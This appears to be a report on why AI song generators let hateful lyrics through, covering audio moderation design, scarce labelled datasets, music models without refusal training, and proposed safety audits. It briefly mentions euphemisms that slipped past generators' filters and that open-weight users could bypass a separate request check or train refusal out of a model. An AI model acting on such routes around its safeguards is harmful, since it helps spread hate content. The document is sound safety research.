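One common explanation is that companies moderate audio by turning it into text, which discards tone, melody and everything else about the sound. This is certainly a problem for speech, where the same sentence can be a joke between friends or a threat. Roblox's *Deploying ML for Voice Safety* (2024) explains that judging voice chat depends on volume and tone as well as words.

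AudioGuard tries to solve this by splitting the work. One component examines the sound for things like a celebrity's voice, while another transcribes the words and checks the text. Each gives a score between 0 and 1, and simple rules combine the scores. For example, a rule might be:

block if (celebrity voice score ≥ 0.8) and (terrorism score ≥ 0.6)

The thresholds here are invented, but the rule has the same form as AudioGuard's. A company can change its policy by editing the rules, without retraining either component. The same design could help with battle nasheeds sung in the voices of cartoon characters, if the first component were trained to recognise those voices.

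This explanation is less convincing for most hateful songs. White power rock sounds much like other rock, so analyzing the music would add little to a filter. The racism is in the lyrics, which a song generator usually has as text before it produces the audio. Transcription errors are a weakness when a platform receives only a recording, but they are becoming less common. In tests by Lei and colleagues in 2025, software got about 11 percent of the words wrong in original songs. Kang and colleagues made their text filter more reliable by training it on transcripts with realistic mistakes.

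Music sometimes changes what a song means. Lyrics about a dying white race might seem noble over a slow piano and ridiculous over a circus march, though the transcript would be the same. A filter that could detect the march would still have to classify the song as mockery of racists or a sincere expression of racism.

### Scarce examples of hateful music

Developers need labelled examples to train and test a filter, and few exist for songs. In *The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)*, Kaur, Kaur and colleagues (2026) note that lyrics are under-represented in research on toxic language. They kept 397 of 620 Punjabi songs from YouTube and cut them into 2,396 segments of about 30 seconds. Four native speakers labelled 705 of the segments toxic, about three-quarters of them for violence.

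Kaur and colleagues' dataset of Punjabi songs contains about 20 hours of music. For the latest version of its voice classifier, Roblox used 29,000 hours of speech labelled by people and another 250,000 hours labelled by software. Labelled text is also much more plentiful. HateXplain, one of the datasets that Kaur and colleagues compare with theirs, has more than 20,000 social media posts, each marked with the words that led people to call it hateful. The Punjabi songs are also only loosely relevant to extremism, since the dataset counts a boast about gangsters as toxic.

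Copyright makes such collections hard to share. Kaur and colleagues publish their labels and links to the YouTube videos but not the lyrics or recordings, so anyone using the dataset depends on the videos staying online. This would be a bigger problem for racist songs, because a platform that enforces its rules will delete the examples researchers need. Distributing recordings that incite hatred can also be a crime in some countries, and a public archive of white power music would be useful to its fans as well as to researchers.

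But companies can overcome a shortage of labelled examples if they make it a priority. Roblox says it began with "effectively zero labeled data". It trained the first open version of its classifier on 2,400 hours of English speech that software had labelled, and has since expanded the training data more than a hundredfold. After the first system launched and began notifying players about violations, reports of abuse per hour of speech fell by more than half in the United States. This result is encouraging, although other changes on the platform may have contributed to it.

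Researchers could also generate the songs they need. Kang and colleagues made much of their benchmark with synthetic voices, and *SongEcho* (2026), which describes a model for making cover versions, avoided copyright problems by training only on AI-generated music. A company could take an existing collection of labelled hateful text, have a model sing it in a dozen genres, and get thousands of labelled songs without copying anyone's recording. These songs would be more useful for testing whether a filter can recognise sung words than whether it can identify hateful meaning, because social media posts make poor lyrics and lack the allusions that real propaganda songs rely on. The company would also have to keep a large library of hateful songs secure.

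A separate collection for every language may not be necessary. Kang and colleagues trained their text filter only on English and found that it improved in all 17 languages they tested. But they used machine translation to produce the other languages, so the test is weak evidence of how well the filter would handle local slang or the Arabic euphemisms that got past song generators in 2024.

### Models that never learned to refuse

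*Synthetic Voices, Real Threats* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o-mini-audio, which is built on a large language model, refused to voice more than 80 percent of the sentences in one hate-speech dataset, whereas conventional text-to-speech systems voice whatever text they receive. Many song generators resemble the conventional systems in this respect.

Chatbots learn to refuse mainly after their basic training, when developers reward some answers and discourage others. Ziv, Chen and colleagues (*MR-FLOWDPO*, 2025) point out that most audio generators have no comparable stage. They added such a stage to two instrumental music models, rewarding music that matches the description, has good production quality and keeps a consistent rhythm. Those criteria are reasonable for music without words.

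Lei and colleagues used a related method on LeVo, which does sing. They trained the model to prefer the song with clearer lyrics in some pairs, the one closer to the requested style in others, and the more attractive music in roughly 60,000 more. The training reduced the error rate in sung sounds from 10.6 to 7.2 percent. This kind of method can teach a chatbot to refuse racist requests, but Lei and colleagues used it to make LeVo sing more clearly, whatever the request.

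Developers could add training pairs in which the model hums or stays silent instead of singing a slur. But a music model needs to represent how words sound more than what they mean, so it might be a poor judge of anything subtler than a slur. For a hosted service, it is easier to screen requests with a separate language model, as Kim and colleagues did for Music Arena, so a music model's inability to refuse is a weak excuse for a company that controls its own servers. Built-in refusal matters much more for open-weight models, because users can leave out the separate check. They could also train the refusal out of the model, but that takes more skill.

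### Lawsuits and small teams

Copyright has been the most expensive legal problem for song generators, and their safeguards reflect that. Suno's Safety Center page lists eight kinds of prohibited content, with intellectual property first and violence and hate fifth. The only checks it describes in any detail compare users' submissions with existing recordings and lyrics.

Chatbot developers have also faced copyright suits and still publish safety tests, so lawsuits can't be the whole explanation. Embarrassment may partly explain the difference. People share screenshots of racist chatbot replies that show the company's product, whereas a racist song can circulate for months before anyone asks which generator made it. Copyright concerns have also led to some useful technology, since a system that can recognise stolen lyrics in a recording already has much of what it needs to find hateful ones.

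Small safety teams are another plausible cause, but there is little evidence either way. Suno doesn't say on its safety page how many people work on safety. In 2024, ElevenLabs was scanning the output of its audio products with OpenAI's text-and-image moderation tool and its own systems, according to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*. Using a general-purpose tool is sensible for a young company, but harmful content that the tool misses can also get through in the audio product.

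Google is not short of safety staff, yet it published safety results for Gemini 3.5 Flash and none for Lyria 3. A larger safety team at Suno would probably help, but Google's example suggests that priorities matter at least as much as headcount.

### What music researchers worry about

Papers on music models often include a short statement about ethics or misuse. *HeartMuLa* (2026) describes a family of open models that includes a song generator, and *MusicSTAR* (2026) describes a model that makes a song from one long description. *ARIA* (2026) describes a system that helps people write Cantonese lyrics to fit a melody. In *Getting Motif-ated*, Yang, Rudin and colleagues (2026) train a model to build melodies from a short musical idea.

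| Paper | Concerns in its statement |
|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues, on LeVo | Misinformation, deepfake audio, "any harmful content" |
| *HeartMuLa* | Copyright, labels for AI-generated music, watermarking |
| *SongEcho* | Copyright, non-commercial use |
| Lei and colleagues, on LeVo 2 | Copyright, academic use |
| Yang and colleagues | "The paper poses no such risks" |
| *ARIA* | Copyright, accidental imitation of lyrics, privacy of study participants |
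| *MusicSTAR* | "misleading or infringing content" |

Five of the seven mention copyright or infringement. The first LeVo paper has the broadest statement, and Lei and colleagues also promised constraints and usage guidelines when they released the model. *ARIA* is the most surprising case. It describes a system for writing lyrics, which is where hateful words enter a song, but its ethics section covers only the risk of copying someone else's words.

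Yang and colleagues' answer is reasonable, though it looks complacent beside the others. It uses stock wording from a checklist that NeurIPS, a major AI conference, gives to authors, and it responds to a question about releasing models with a high risk of misuse. Their model writes melodies as musical notation, without words or a singing voice, so it would be of very little use to a propagandist.

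Seven papers are a small sample, and a few lines at the end of a paper are weak evidence of what its authors think or do. *HeartMuLa*, for instance, includes a watermarking model, which is more useful than a written discussion of risks. Still, the pattern fits the field's wider interests. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* has a chapter on training data and the law, and it finds that 43 of the 105 entries in its tables give the data source only as undisclosed, in-house or collected from the web. The usual complaint about this secrecy is that musicians can't tell whether a model was trained on their work, but outsiders also can't check whether it was trained on music by white power bands.

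Researchers who study online hate have focused more on text and, to some extent, pictures than on audio. The datasets reviewed by Kaur and colleagues include 10,000 memes and 43 hours of video from BitChute, a video-sharing site. It is less clear that organisations monitoring extremists neglect audio, since ADL, ISD and ICCT have all published work on songs or cloned voices. But anyone can search a forum for a slur in seconds, while finding it in a thousand songs means transcribing or listening to them. Monitors are therefore likely to find songs through their titles and captions, and to miss songs whose titles and captions seem innocent.

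### What money could fix

The cheapest improvement would be for companies to publish what they already measure. A company without such measurements could start with a fairly small test. Suppose it submits 1,000 hateful sets of lyrics to its own generator and 50 get through, a failure rate of 5 percent. The margin of error is about

1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.014

or 1.4 percentage points, which is precise enough to show whether next year's model is much better or worse. The company could keep the lyrics private, so that extremists couldn't learn from them, and let an outside auditor confirm the totals.

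The test should also include the harmless songs that lyric filters are most likely to block, such as satire. Otherwise, a company could get a perfect score by refusing everything. AudioSafetyBench includes comparable clips, such as news reports and historical discussions that contain alarming words.

Money could also pay for labelled songs, better transcription and a language model to check each request. None of these needs a scientific breakthrough, and Roblox has shown that a determined company can make a lot of progress with speech in a few years. Songs may take longer because of the music behind the voice, but song generators usually have the intended words.

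Disagreement between listeners is much harder to fix. All four of Kaur and colleagues' annotators labelled the same 158 segments, with the lyrics, sound and video available to them. Researchers measure agreement of this kind with a statistic called kappa, which allows for the fact that people sometimes agree by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by luck) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by luck)

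Kappa was 0.65, which researchers usually call substantial agreement. If toxic segments were as common in this group as in the whole dataset, at 29 percent, two annotators would agree by chance about 58 percent of the time and would actually agree about 86 percent of the time. They would disagree on about one segment in seven. Clearer instructions might reduce that somewhat, but native speakers who have heard the song and watched the video still disagree, so no filter can match everyone's judgement.

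Ambiguity doesn't explain well why so few tests on songs have been published, because people also disagree about hateful text. But it does limit how good the results of those tests could be. More labelled examples wouldn't settle whether the Dutch song against asylum centres is a legitimate protest or a racist one, because people who know the lyrics still disagree.
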